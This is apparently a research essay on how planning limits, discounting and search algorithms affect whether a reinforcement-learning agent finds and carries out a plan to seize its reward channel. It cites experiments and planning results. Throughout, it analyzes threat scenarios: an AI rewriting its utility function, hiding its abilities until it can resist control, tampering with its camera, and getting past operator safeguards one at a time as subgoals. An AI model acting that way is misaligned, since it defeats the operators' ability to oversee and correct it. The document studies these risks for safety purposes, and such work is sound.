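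The less demanding seizure works the same way. The agent values starting at once less than starting one step later but more than starting two steps later, so if it foresees its own later preferences, it begins within two steps. With the more demanding seizure, every later self will also prefer work to starting immediately. The agent can foresee this, but foresight alone is not enough to make it start. It would also have to bind its later selves to the plan.

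Miller and Yampolskiy consider how an advanced AI might do so. It could rewrite its utility function so that the weights depend on the time since the rewrite as well as on the delay. In the expensive example, the agent would then carry out its plan, starting its preparations 24 steps later. The rewritten weights are a form of power discounting, with age counted from the rewrite, so the horizon would also begin to grow. The AI might instead restrict its future self's resources, intelligence or information.

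The AI's creators may have blocked such changes, and the AI may decide against them or hide its ability to make them until it is strong enough to resist control. Miller and Yampolskiy urge programmers to choose a time-consistent utility function if they can, since this makes an AI somewhat easier to align. Consistency does seem to make an AI easier to predict, but it also removes the procrastination that might have delayed a demanding plan to seize reward.

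Removing discounting can also cause delay. Under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy", Hutter describes an agent that earns l days of paid holiday by first working √l consecutive days without reward. With a lifetime of 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and then take 100 off. A longer life justifies a longer stretch of work, and an agent with an infinite life works forever and never collects any reward. Similarly, an undiscounted agent might never seize its reward channel if it could always make its eventual hold more secure by preparing a little longer.

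This is a peculiarity of infinite horizons, and even slight discounting removes it. In the environment with rewards of 1/2, 2/3 and so on, an agent with γ = 0.999 waits 30 steps and then takes a reward of about 0.97.

### An experiment with three kinds of discounting

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested several of these predictions in a simulation. The agent had two actions. One gave a reward of 4 immediately. The other gave nothing for five steps and then 1,000 on the sixth, after which the agent could start again. If the agent switched to the immediate reward partway through, it lost all its progress. The agent knew these rules from the start, so its behavior didn't depend on learning.

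The agent planned using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. The search looked 10 steps ahead with 10,000 samples for geometric and hyperbolic discounting, and 7 steps ahead with 100,000 samples for power discounting. Finding the large reward required searching at least 7 steps ahead, so the experiment tested whether the agent would value a delayed reward that its search could reach. Over 200 steps, always taking the immediate reward earned 792, while always waiting earned 33,000.

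| Discounting | Setting | Behavior | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | γ up to 0.4 | Immediate reward only | 792 |
| Geometric | γ = 0.5 | Erratic switching | – |
| Geometric | γ of 0.6 or more | Always waits | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic | κ below 1.8 | Immediate reward only | 792 |
| Hyperbolic | κ = 1.8 | Plans to wait, never does | 792 |
| Hyperbolic | κ above 1.8 | Always waits | 33,000 |
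| Power | β = 1.01 | Changes from immediate to delayed reward | 15,412 |

Under power discounting, the agent took only the small, immediate reward for about 100 steps. It then alternated between collecting the large reward and returning to the small one for a few steps. These returns became shorter until the agent waited for the large reward every time. Lamont and colleagues also compared each action with the plan the agent had made one step earlier, and found no departures from that plan under geometric or power discounting.

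At κ = 1.8, the hyperbolic agent broke its plan at all 200 steps. Each time, it planned to take the immediate reward once more and then spend six steps earning the large one. Lamont and colleagues describe this as eternal procrastination.

The qualitative pattern fits the theory, but the numbers are less reliable. A larger κ should make an agent more shortsighted, but the experiment found the reverse. By direct calculation from the published weights and rewards, waiting is the better choice at every κ tested, and under power discounting it is better from the first step. Something in the software or the search must have contributed to the 100-step delay and to the turning point at 1.8. Lamont and colleagues say that the results depend on suitable search settings, and that later versions of the software may need different ones. These figures are therefore not a sound basis for estimating how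 long a real agent would stay shortsighted.

The environment contained no reward tampering. The large reward was a legitimate part of the task, no operator could interfere, and a failed attempt wasted only a few steps. The experiment supports only the claim that an agent with a fixed objective and a fixed model of its world can switch from taking quick rewards to pursuing delayed ones just by getting older. Good behavior early in such an agent's life is therefore weak evidence about how it will behave later.

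*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) does describe a separate demonstration of tampering on the simulation platform. An agent searches a maze for a source of reward until a tile that lets it modify itself comes within its planning horizon of six steps. It then heads straight for the tile, and afterward everything it perceives is maximally rewarding. The agent's distance from the tile changes, but its horizon stays the same throughout.

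## What a tree search of limited depth can find

The agent in that maze ignored the self-modification tile until its search could reach it. The earlier calculations assumed that the agent already had a complete seizure plan to compare with ordinary work. In practice, an agent must first find that plan with a limited number of simulations, even if it has a perfect model and would value seizure.

### Trying every sequence

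*Exhaustive lookahead* simulates every sequence of actions up to some depth, adds up the rewards along each one, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total. With k actions available at each step, there are k^d sequences of d steps. For 10 actions and a 20-step plan, there are 10^20 sequences, which would take more than 3,000 years to simulate at a billion per second. Simulating a billion sequences in total reaches a depth of only 9, and a thousand times more computation adds three steps.

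| Sequences simulated | Depth with 2 actions | Depth with 10 actions | Depth with 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million | 19 | 6 | 3 |
| A billion | 29 | 9 | 4 |
| A trillion | 39 | 12 | 6 |
| A million billion | 49 | 15 | 7 |

An agent with fewer actions to choose from can search deeper, but its plans often need more steps. An agent that presses single keys might need twenty steps to enter a command that another agent can send with one action.

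### Beyond the last simulated step

The simplest planner ignores any reward after its last simulated step, so it behaves like an agent whose horizon is no longer than its search depth, even if its discount factor is close to 1. A search that only just reaches the first reward from a seizure is therefore too shallow to favor the seizure, because it must include enough of that reward to outweigh what was lost during preparation.

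In the running example with γ = 0.99, r = 0.9, b = 0.8 and certain success, an agent that could weigh the entire future would accept up to 68 steps of preparation. But a search without a value estimate has to go 46 steps deep before it ranks even a 20-step preparation above ordinary work. With 10 actions available at each step, there are 10^46 action sequences of that length. A good value estimate at the moment of success would make the last 26 steps unnecessary.

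Hans Berliner, a computer chess researcher, called errors of this kind the *horizon effect*. A chess program that is about to lose a bishop may give up a pawn to delay the loss by a couple of moves. If the delay pushes the loss past the last simulated move, the program counts the bishop as saved. But it has lost a pawn, and the bishop is still in danger.

The same error can encourage tampering. Suppose that holding a piece of paper in front of the camera raises the reward per step from 0.9 to 1, and that the operators shut the agent down ten steps later. At γ = 0.99, tampering is worth 9.6 in total and ordinary work is worth 90. A search eight steps deep doesn't reach the shutdown, so it values tampering at 7.7 and work at 7.0, and the agent tampers.

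With a search of 11 steps, the best sequence is to work for one more step and then tamper, because the shutdown then falls just after the last step searched. At the next step, the best sequence is the same, so the agent keeps working, much like the procrastinating agents described earlier. A very shallow search can therefore prevent a long seizure but make crude tampering more likely.

The search also starts from the agent's current position, which changes as the agent acts. In the running example, an agent that searches nine steps ahead won't start a 20-step preparation, but it will finish one once four steps or fewer remain. If the agent's job happens to bring it that close, perhaps by giving it most of the access it needs, it never has to find the earlier part of the plan.

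### Sampling what might happen

When actions have uncertain results, the tree must also branch on every possible outcome of each action. If one action can lead to a million different states, exhaustive lookahead is impractical after two or three steps. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) gives a planning method that avoids this problem and needs only a simulator of the environment.

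The algorithm starts at the current state, runs each action C times in the simulator, and records the resulting states. It repeats this from each of those states, down to a depth H. It then gives every state at depth H a value of zero and works back up the tree. An action's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the average value of its C sampled next states, and a state's value is that of its best action.

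The tree has roughly (kC)^H branches. C depends on the discount factor and on how accurate the plan has to be, but not on how many states the environment has. A few samples can give a good estimate of an action's average value, which is all the planner needs, even though they give a poor picture of everything that might follow the action.

A planner can handle a very large number of states more easily than a distant reward. Suppose no reward exceeds 1 and the agent's total discounted reward must come within 0.1 of the best possible. The formulas in Kearns and colleagues' proof then require a search depth of 101 steps at γ = 0.9 and 1,742 steps at γ = 0.99. With two actions and γ = 0.9, C, the number of samples drawn for each action at each node, is more than eight trillion. Nobody would run the algorithm with these numbers, which come from a worst-case guarantee, and Kearns and colleagues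 discuss more practical versions. But the numbers illustrate how discounting and search depth differ as limits. An engineer can raise γ from 0.9 to 0.99 by editing one setting, and the agent will immediately value much longer plans, but its search will be no better at finding them.

Kearns and colleagues state that, without further assumptions, the computation required unavoidably grows exponentially with the horizon. Suppose, for example, that exactly one of the 10^20 sequences leads to control of the reward channel and that all the others produce identical rewards. Simulating a wrong sequence rules out only that sequence, so a search method with no prior knowledge of where to look would have to try about half of them on average.

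### Monte Carlo tree search

Most problems are kinder than this, because a poor result often shows that a whole family of plans is poor. Monte Carlo tree search, the method that Lamont and colleagues' agents used, takes advantage of this by letting early results decide where to simulate next. Its best-known version is UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced in 2006. A common form of it repeats four steps until time runs out:

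1. Start at the present situation and move down the tree of simulated futures, choosing an action at each point by the rule below.
2. On reaching a point that the search hasn't visited before, add it to the tree.
3. Continue from there with random actions until the last step of the horizon.
4. Add up the rewards and use the total to update the average at every point along the way.

The agent then takes the action with the best average. While moving down the tree, the search tries any untried action first. After that, it picks the action with the highest score

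$$\bar{X}_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar{X}_a$ is the average result of action a so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, N is the number of visits to the present point, and $n_a$ is the number of those visits that continued with a. Here C is a constant that sets the size of the second term, a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried.

Suppose a point has had 100 visits. The search chose action A 90 times, with an average result of 0.8, and action B 10 times, with an average of 0.6. With C = √2, A scores 1.12 and B scores 1.56, so the next simulation tries B. B's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it, so if B keeps doing badly, the search goes back to A.

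The bonus for a neglected action keeps growing slowly, so UCT always returns to it eventually. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, with a fixed horizon and a suitably scaled bonus, the chance of picking a wrong first action falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. Making that chance small can take an extremely large number of simulations.

### How far a working planner looked

Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) presents the first approximation that a computer can run. It predicts observations and rewards with a mixture of many small models, each of which uses a limited number of recent bits of experience. It plans with a version of UCT that samples simulated observations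 and rewards from these predictions. The simulated experience also updates the predictions during the search, so the planner can choose an action for the information it would give the agent.

In tic-tac-toe, Veness and colleagues gave the agent 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations, and it planned nine steps ahead. Even without counting rewards, that makes more than 10^47 combinations, too many to search exhaustively. The table shows how much search the agent used to play approximately optimally.

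| Task | Actions | Steps ahead | Possible action sequences | Simulations per move | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 4 | 8 | 65,536 | 500 | 0.9 |
| Tiger puzzle | 3 | 5 | 243 | 10,000 | 10.8 |
| 4×4 grid | 4 | 12 | 16.8 million | 1,000 | 0.7 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 9 | 387 million | 5,000 | 8.4 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 3 | 4 | 81 | 10,000 | 4.8 |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3,000 | 1.5 |

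The number of sequences poorly predicts how much search a task needs. Poker has only four sequences, but the cards and the opponent vary, so the planner has to simulate each one many times. In the grid, the planner needed fewer than one simulation for every 16,000 sequences, because many routes through a small grid lead to the same square and a search only has to find one of them. A search doesn't have this advantage when a seizure plan works only if the agent takes the right steps in the right order.

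The longest horizon in the table is 12 steps. Veness and colleagues note that computation time grows only in proportion to the horizon, but this holds for a fixed number of simulations. A longer horizon makes the search tree larger, and covering it equally well takes many more simulations.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) say in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that in most realistic settings, the effective horizon over which an agent values reward is much longer than the horizon that tree search can feasibly cover. Their own agents had γ = 0.99 but searched six steps ahead with 600 simulations, and at that γ the first six steps hold less than 6% of the total discount weight. The planner also wasted simulations on plans that went in circles, because it treated the model as a black box and couldn't detect that two histories had led to the same place.

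One agent picked a guess about where the reward was and acted on it for several steps before picking another. When the guess put the reward more than six steps away, the agent did nothing useful to reach it. At the agent's discount factor γ, a reward seven steps away still counted for about 93% of its full value, so the agent valued the reward but had no plan for getting it.

### When stopping always looks better

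*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a problem on which UCT does far worse than exhaustive lookahead. The agent moves along a chain of D steps and can continue or stop at each one. With D = 10, stopping at once gives a reward of 0.9. Continuing once and then stopping gives 0.8, continuing twice gives 0.7, and so on down to 0 for stopping at the last step. Continuing all ten times gives 1.

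Until the search reaches the end of the chain, every outcome it has found by continuing is worse than stopping. Only the bonus for rarely tried actions can make it continue, and the bonus must do this at every step of the same simulation for the search to reach the end.

Let n_d be the number of simulations that have continued at least d times. When the search finally reaches the end, continuing must have had the higher score at every point on the way. Its average was at least 1/D below the reward for stopping, so its bonus had to make up the difference. With C = √2, this gives

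$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n_{d-1}}{n_d}} \geq \frac{1}{D}, \quad \text{so} \quad n_{d-1} \geq \exp\left(\frac{n_d}{2D^2}\right).$$

The number of visits at each point is therefore at least exponential in the number at the next point, and these exponentials nest from the end back to the start. Coquelin and Munos concluded that UCT might need exp(exp(…exp(2)…)) simulations, with D − 1 exponentials, before it first received the reward of 1. They attributed this to the rule being too optimistic, because it relies too much on early averages and takes a very long time to return to branches that began badly.

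Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, found an oversight in this proof. Near the end of the chain there are only a few visits, and dividing a small number by 2D² gives almost nothing, so the exponential growth doesn't start there. They repaired the proof by showing that the number of visits must at least double with each step back toward the start. After enough doublings the exponential growth begins, and the stack contains at least D − 3 log₂ D − 3 exponentials, rounded down. This is fewer than in the original result, but the number still grows with the length of the chain.

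They also covered the search rule in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs. If those programs' learned guide to promising moves gives both actions equal weight, the search needs at least

$$2^{2^{\lfloor D-1-2\log_2(cD)\rfloor}}$$

simulations, where c sets the size of the bonus. For an 18-step chain with c = 2, this comes to 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. Trying every sequence in the same tree would take 262,144.

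A seizure plan has this shape when preparing for it lowers reward. Suppose an agent counts the next 50 steps equally and earns 0.9 per step for work. It can seize its channel after 20 preparatory steps that earn 0.8 each, and then earn 1 per step. If it never starts preparing, it earns 45. If it goes back to work after one preparatory step, it earns 44.9, and after ten it earns 44. It earns more than 45 only if it finishes, for a total of 46. In the planner's simulations, each further preparatory step therefore lowers the total unless the simulation reaches the seizure.

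When rewards are scaled so that the largest possible total is 1, each step of preparation here loses only 0.002, compared with 0.05 for each step of continuing in a 20-step chain. With so small a loss, Orseau and Munos's argument shows only that the minimum number of simulations doubles with each step. UCT therefore needs at least 2^19 simulations, or about half a million, to complete the plan for the first time, a number well within reach of a modern computer.

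If both lengths are doubled, to 40 preparatory steps and a 100-step window, the stacked exponentials dominate the count before it gets back to the start, and the bound exceeds any conceivable amount of computation. A planner that ends its simulations with random actions isn't subject to the same bound and might complete the plan by luck, but from the first step it would do so only about once in a trillion attempts. UCT also chooses actions by their average results, and one success among thousands of simulations would barely change an average.

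If the agent can prepare without losing any reward, its search scores preparation the same as ordinary work and so neither avoids nor favors it. If designers reward milestones such as gaining access, each preparatory step may score higher than ordinary work, and the same search would then choose the steps one at a time.

The delayed reward in Lamont and colleagues' experiment posed a similar problem on a much smaller scale, because their seven-step search drew 100,000 samples from only 128 possible sequences.

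### How much the worst case matters

*Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that worst-case results don't explain UCT's success in games such as Go, where a program has time for only a limited number of simulations. It instead analyzes simple cases in which UCT succeeds. These cases contain winning strategies two steps long, much shorter than most plans to seize reward would be.

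Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on random game trees, including trees with two moves per turn and up to 20 turns. The number of simulations it needed to settle on the right move was about the square root of the number of move sequences in the tree. At that rate, with 10 actions per step, a billion simulations would reach a depth of 18 instead of 9, and a thousand times more computation would add six steps instead of three. The number of simulations still grows exponentially with depth. These games also suit tree search because every move adds to or subtracts from the final score, so even a short sequence of good moves tends to improve the result. When a plan to seize reward requires losses at first, its early moves make the result worse.

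The extreme bounds are also easy to avoid by changing the algorithm. Orseau and Munos observe that a search avoids them if it never revisits a finished sequence, provided the chain's results are certain and its sequences end. Coquelin and Munos themselves proposed several alternatives. One enlarges the bonus near the start of the tree, where the early averages are least reliable. Another treats every complete sequence as a separate option and compares them all directly. Even in the worst case, the reward these methods lose on inferior sequences grows as a single exponential in the depth.

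The version with the larger bonus is safer, but it would still take about as long as in the worst case even if every sequence on one side of the tree paid 0 and every sequence on the other paid 1. Coquelin and Munos also proposed a method that assumes similar sequences have similar rewards, which lets it discard poor branches quickly. That assumption fails for a seizure plan in which leaving out the last step loses the entire gain, so the method might discard the branch that contains the plan.

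Domshlak and Feldman, in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best tree search for an agent that makes a series of decisions. It would therefore be unwise to rely on UCT's particular weakness to keep an agent safe. A developer could replace UCT to improve performance on the task, and the new search might find a plan to seize reward that UCT missed.

The exponential amount of computation still needed after such improvements depends on how rare the successful sequences are. If only one of 10^20 sequences leads to seizure, no blind search will find it. If one in a million does, random sampling will find one after about a million attempts, even in a tree of the same size. Successful sequences are less rare when some steps can be done in any order or in several ways, as is often true of real plans.

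None of these results gives the fraction of plans that would succeed in seizing a real reward channel, but operators can influence it. If an agent can pass a safeguard only by choosing the right one of ten actions, that safeguard makes success ten times rarer, so three of them cancel out a thousandfold increase in computation. This works only if the safeguards give no sign of progress. If the simulated reward rises whenever the agent gets past one, the search can solve them separately, in about ten attempts each.

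## How a shallow search can still reach a distant goal

An agent that looks only a few steps ahead can still act on a payoff far beyond its last simulated step if it has other knowledge or skills to draw on. Few working agents search as blindly as the planners described so far. Most have learned from experience which positions tend to turn out well, and many can carry out long routines without choosing each step afresh. Language models also start with a great deal of knowledge about how people get things done.

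### Learned value estimates

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how AlphaZero plays board games toward a result that its search doesn't reach. Each simulated game stops at a position that the search hasn't examined before, and a neural network estimates the final result from there, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The program trains the network on games it plays against itself, moving the estimate for every position in a game toward that game's actual result. A position 40 moves from checkmate can therefore get a score that reflects the checkmate, even though the search never reaches it. In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a champion chess program, and lost none of their 100 games.

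A small version of the running example shows how value spreads backward from a payoff. The preparation takes four steps and always succeeds, with γ = 0.99, r = 0.9 and b = 0.8. Holding the channel is worth 100, and doing ordinary work forever is worth 90. The agent searches one step ahead, adding the immediate reward to 0.99 times its value estimate for the next state.

At first the agent has only worked, so it values every state at 90. Preparing then looks worth 0.8 + 0.99 × 90 = 89.9, slightly less than working, so the agent doesn't prepare. Now suppose it learns that holding the channel is worth 100. Training makes repeated passes over the states, each time replacing every estimate with the best result of a one-step search from that state.

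| Preparatory steps completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (channel seized) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first pass | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| After 1 pass | 90 | 90 | 90 | 99.8 | 100 |
| After 2 passes | 90 | 90 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100 |
| After 3 passes | 90 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100 |
| After 4 passes | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100 |

After three passes, a one-step search from the start gives preparation a value of 99.2 and work a value of 90, so the agent begins preparing. A 20-step plan would take 19 passes with a one-step search, or 15 if the agent searched five steps ahead. Search depth and training can therefore substitute for each other. Passing over every state is practical only in small problems, but AlphaZero's method doesn't require it, because it uses the result of each game to adjust the estimates for all of that game's positions at once.

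The process depends on the 100 in the last column. If the agent has never held the channel, and its model contains no information about the value of holding it, the estimates stay at 90 however long training continues. AlphaZero sees a final result in every game and can lose millions of games without harm, but an agent can't practice taking over its reward channel this way if the operators respond to its first failure.

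An agent might not need practice at controlling its reward to estimate what that control would be worth. If it has adopted Cohen's camera model, it can calculate the value of controlling the camera without ever having done so. Neural networks also tend to give similar estimates to similar situations. If an agent has usually earned more when it had more access to its computer system, its network may assign a high value to levels of access it has never had. That estimate could easily be wrong, but it could still lead a shallow search toward the reward channel.

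### How much lookahead learning agents need

A cruder way to estimate value is to act at random from the last searched step onward and average the total rewards. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, found that this works surprisingly often. They collected 155 environments from common benchmarks: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen set and 33 small grid worlds. All were deterministic and lasted between 10 and 200 steps. They listed every state in each environment to calculate the best policy exactly, then trained two standard deep learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, for five million steps per environment.

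In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent could play perfectly by always choosing the action that would give the highest average total reward if every later action were random. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

To measure how much lookahead the remaining environments required, they designed a simple algorithm. It tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random playouts, and takes the first action of the best sequence. With A actions available at each step, their measure is

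$$H = \min_k\left(k + \log_A m_k\right),$$

where $m_k$ is the smallest number of playouts that gives at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The logarithm converts playouts into equivalent steps of search, so with three actions, nine playouts count as two steps. The algorithm needs about $T^2A^H$ steps of experience in an environment that lasts T steps. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN each solved it in under 1.5 million steps, whereas the worst case for a problem of that length is about 10^25. Across the environments that PPO solved, the predictions based on H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the training it needed, compared with 0.24 for worst-case predictions.

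Laidlaw and colleagues call H the "effective horizon". It measures how hard it is to find the best policy in a particular environment, whereas the effective horizon of a discounting agent measures how far ahead rewards carry weight in its objective. A low H therefore gives no reason to think that an agent is myopic. In the Freeway example, all 50 steps count equally, so the 5% effective horizon in the discounting sense is 48 steps, while H is at most 10.2.

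Delay alone doesn't make a plan hard to find, as measured by H. If only one sequence of T actions earns a reward, H is about T, and random playouts don't help. But if every correct action earns a point and the agent receives all its points at the end, H hardly depends on T, because random playouts still score higher on average after a good start than after a bad one.

Some seizure plans have this helpful structure. One example is the earlier agent that counts 50 steps equally and can seize its channel after 20 preparatory steps, provided it keeps its progress whenever it goes back to work. If it chooses at random between working and preparing, it finishes the preparation in more than nine playouts out of ten. Preparing first raises the average total by about 0.18, and 200 playouts of each action are enough to detect this more than 99% of the time. The same comparison favors preparing at every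 later step, so a one-step search would carry out the entire plan. When going back to work ended the attempt, UCT needed at least half a million simulations to complete the plan once.

If the agent had ten actions and only one of them were preparation, fewer than one random playout in ten million would finish preparing, so the agent would keep working. Operators who shut the agent down after clumsy attempts would have a similar effect, because most random playouts would then end in shutdown and lower the estimated value of preparing. Few benchmark games contain such obstacles, so the high proportion that Laidlaw and colleagues found probably doesn't apply to guarded reward channels.

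### Subgoals and multi-step actions

Random playouts do badly with ten actions because they pick a new action at random at every step. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) describes agents that can choose whole courses of action, called *options*. An option consists of the set of states in which the agent can start it, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. An option for opening a door might be available wherever there is a door, contain a policy for reaching and turning the knob, and stop when the door is open.

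If an option o starts in state s and lasts k steps, its value is

$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}R_k + \gamma^k V(s_k)\right],$$

where $s_k$ is the state in which it ends. A single choice in the search now covers k steps, but the formula still multiplies later value by γ^k. Options therefore make long plans easier to find without making the agent value them more.

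An agent that chooses among 10 actions at each of 20 steps has 10^20 possible plans. If the plan divides into four known subgoals and the agent has 10 options for reaching each one, there are only 10^4 combinations, or 10,000. If the agent instead knows the subgoals but must discover a five-step route to each, it has to try at most 4 × 10^5 sequences, or 400,000, as long as it can tell when it has reached a subgoal.

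An agent can often tell that a step has worked even if its reward hasn't changed, for example because a password is accepted or a file opens. This makes a chain of safeguards less protective. Operators can keep the reward flat until the agent gets past the last safeguard, but an agent that treats each safeguard as a subgoal can still get past them separately.

Sutton and colleagues tested options in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each room had two options, one for walking to each of its hallways. When the goal was a hallway and the agent planned with single moves, accurate values spread by one square per pass. With the hallway options, every square had an accurate value after two passes. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never solve the task, because they always ended in a hallway. With single moves added, the values spread square by square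 for two passes until they reached a hallway, then spread from room to room. By the fourth pass, they were nearly correct everywhere.

An agent might similarly build most of a plan to seize reward from routines it learned for ordinary work, such as requesting permissions or starting programs, and search only for the few steps those routines don't cover. But Sutton and colleagues gave their planner both the options and an accurate model of where each one led. They also note that badly chosen options, or too many of them, can slow planning.

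An agent can learn options by watching other agents. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the next action of expert agents that visited colored locations in a certain order. Some agents moved through a grid, and others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The training data contained no rewards and no labels for the subgoals, but the networks still developed internal representations of the location an agent was heading for.

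The new tasks combined the locations in longer, unfamiliar orders and gave a single reward for completing the sequence. When the pretrained network chose one action at a time, it succeeded about once in a million attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning failed because it received too few rewards to learn from. Kobayashi and colleagues then added a second network that controlled the first one's internal activity and learned when to switch from one subgoal to the next. Reinforcement learning over these switches reached a high success rate. They caution that the setting was simple and controlled. Still, the experiment suggests that an agent can find a long plan without being rewarded for intermediate steps. Here the agent learned the steps by imitation and used reward only to find the right combination.

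### Prior knowledge as a source of plans

Modest prior knowledge makes success much more likely. If earlier training gives the right action a 50% probability at each step of the same 20-step plan, the agent completes the plan about once in a million attempts instead of once in 10^20. At 90% per step, it succeeds about once in eight attempts.

A language model may write out a whole plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models without tools 360 newly generated planning problems, such as rearranging blocks or delivering goods by truck, and checked every plan with a program. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's strongest model at the time, solved 245. The best conventional planning program, which had won a track of an international competition in 2023, solved 234 within its limits of 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem.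 Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Several valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one had 1,729.

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell to 231, GPT-5's fell to 152, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 157 to 93. Gemini wrote much longer reasoning on the renamed problems, so it seems to have partly made up for the missing knowledge with extra computation. In four of the eight problem types, it still recognized the underlying puzzle from its structure.

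These problems came with a complete description of every action and its effects. No agent would have such a description of its operators and their safeguards. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) tested language models on tasks where they use tools and see the results. Every model was correct less often when predicting its next three actions than when predicting only the next one. A model may therefore write a plausible outline for seizing reward, perhaps drawn from security reports or fiction, but get the details of a particular system wrong. Even so, the outline would divide the search into subgoals.

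Operators can read written plans, but it is harder to establish whether models also plan without writing anything down. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require two kinds of evidence. The model must contain a representation of a future word that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation must shape the words leading up to it. They tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an" instead of "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually succeeded, while the smallest ones always wrote "a". When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the internal features for "accountant" and similar words, successful models wrote "an" less often.

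Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen changed the features that represented the rhyme, and the larger models then ended the second line with a new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before it had not adapted to the new ending, and the new rhyme was equally likely after the original wording. They contrast this with an earlier result in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku chose words to lead up to a rhyme it had already selected. They conclude that silent planning grows with model size, but that planning several words ahead was rare even in the largest Qwen model they examined.

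How far ahead a model appears to plan also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the computation before a model's first output word was related mainly to the next few words in a grammar task, but to much more distant words in a path-finding task. This evidence is weaker, because information about a later word can be present without the model using it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes representations that are merely compatible with planning from those that drive the output. The clearest evidence of long plans therefore still comes from models that write out their reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may put more pressure on models to plan without writing the plan out, because a model trained this way has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier words.

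### Inaccurate models and untried plans

A plan that comes from a value estimate, an option or a text is only as good as the predictions behind it. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that an agent with an inaccurate model can do better by planning less far ahead, even if computation is free. They separated the discount factor that defines success, γ_eval, from a lower one, γ, that the agent uses when it plans. If the agent has seen n results of each action in each state and knows the rewards, then with probability at least 1 − δ its loss compared with the best policy is no more than

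$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and Π_γ is the set of policies that would be best at discount factor γ for some pattern of transitions between states. The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, which shrinks as γ rises toward γ_eval. The second is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

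The second term grows partly because a longer horizon gives the agent more policies to choose from. At γ = 0 only one policy can be best, unless two actions tie for the highest immediate reward. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be best when γ is close enough to 1. An agent that picks the best-looking policy from a larger set is more likely to pick one that looks good only because of errors in its model.

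Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random environments of that size, with γ_eval = 0.99. The agent learned its model from between 5 and 50 short records of random behavior. On average, the best γ for planning was between 0.4 and 0.65, and it was higher when the agent had more records. Even at 0.65, Hutter's quasi-horizon is only about three steps, compared with 100 at γ_eval. They found the same pattern in a UCT search that had an accurate simulator but limited time. Searching to an intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

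More recent agents behave similarly. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning horizon of an agent with a learned model and found the best results at 6 to 14 steps on all four control tasks. At 20 steps, the agent performed 8.8% to 85.8% worse on three of the tasks than it did with its usual six.

Designers may choose a short planning horizon purely for performance, and they will have a reason to lengthen it as the model improves. But better data give an agent no reason to abandon a myopic objective.

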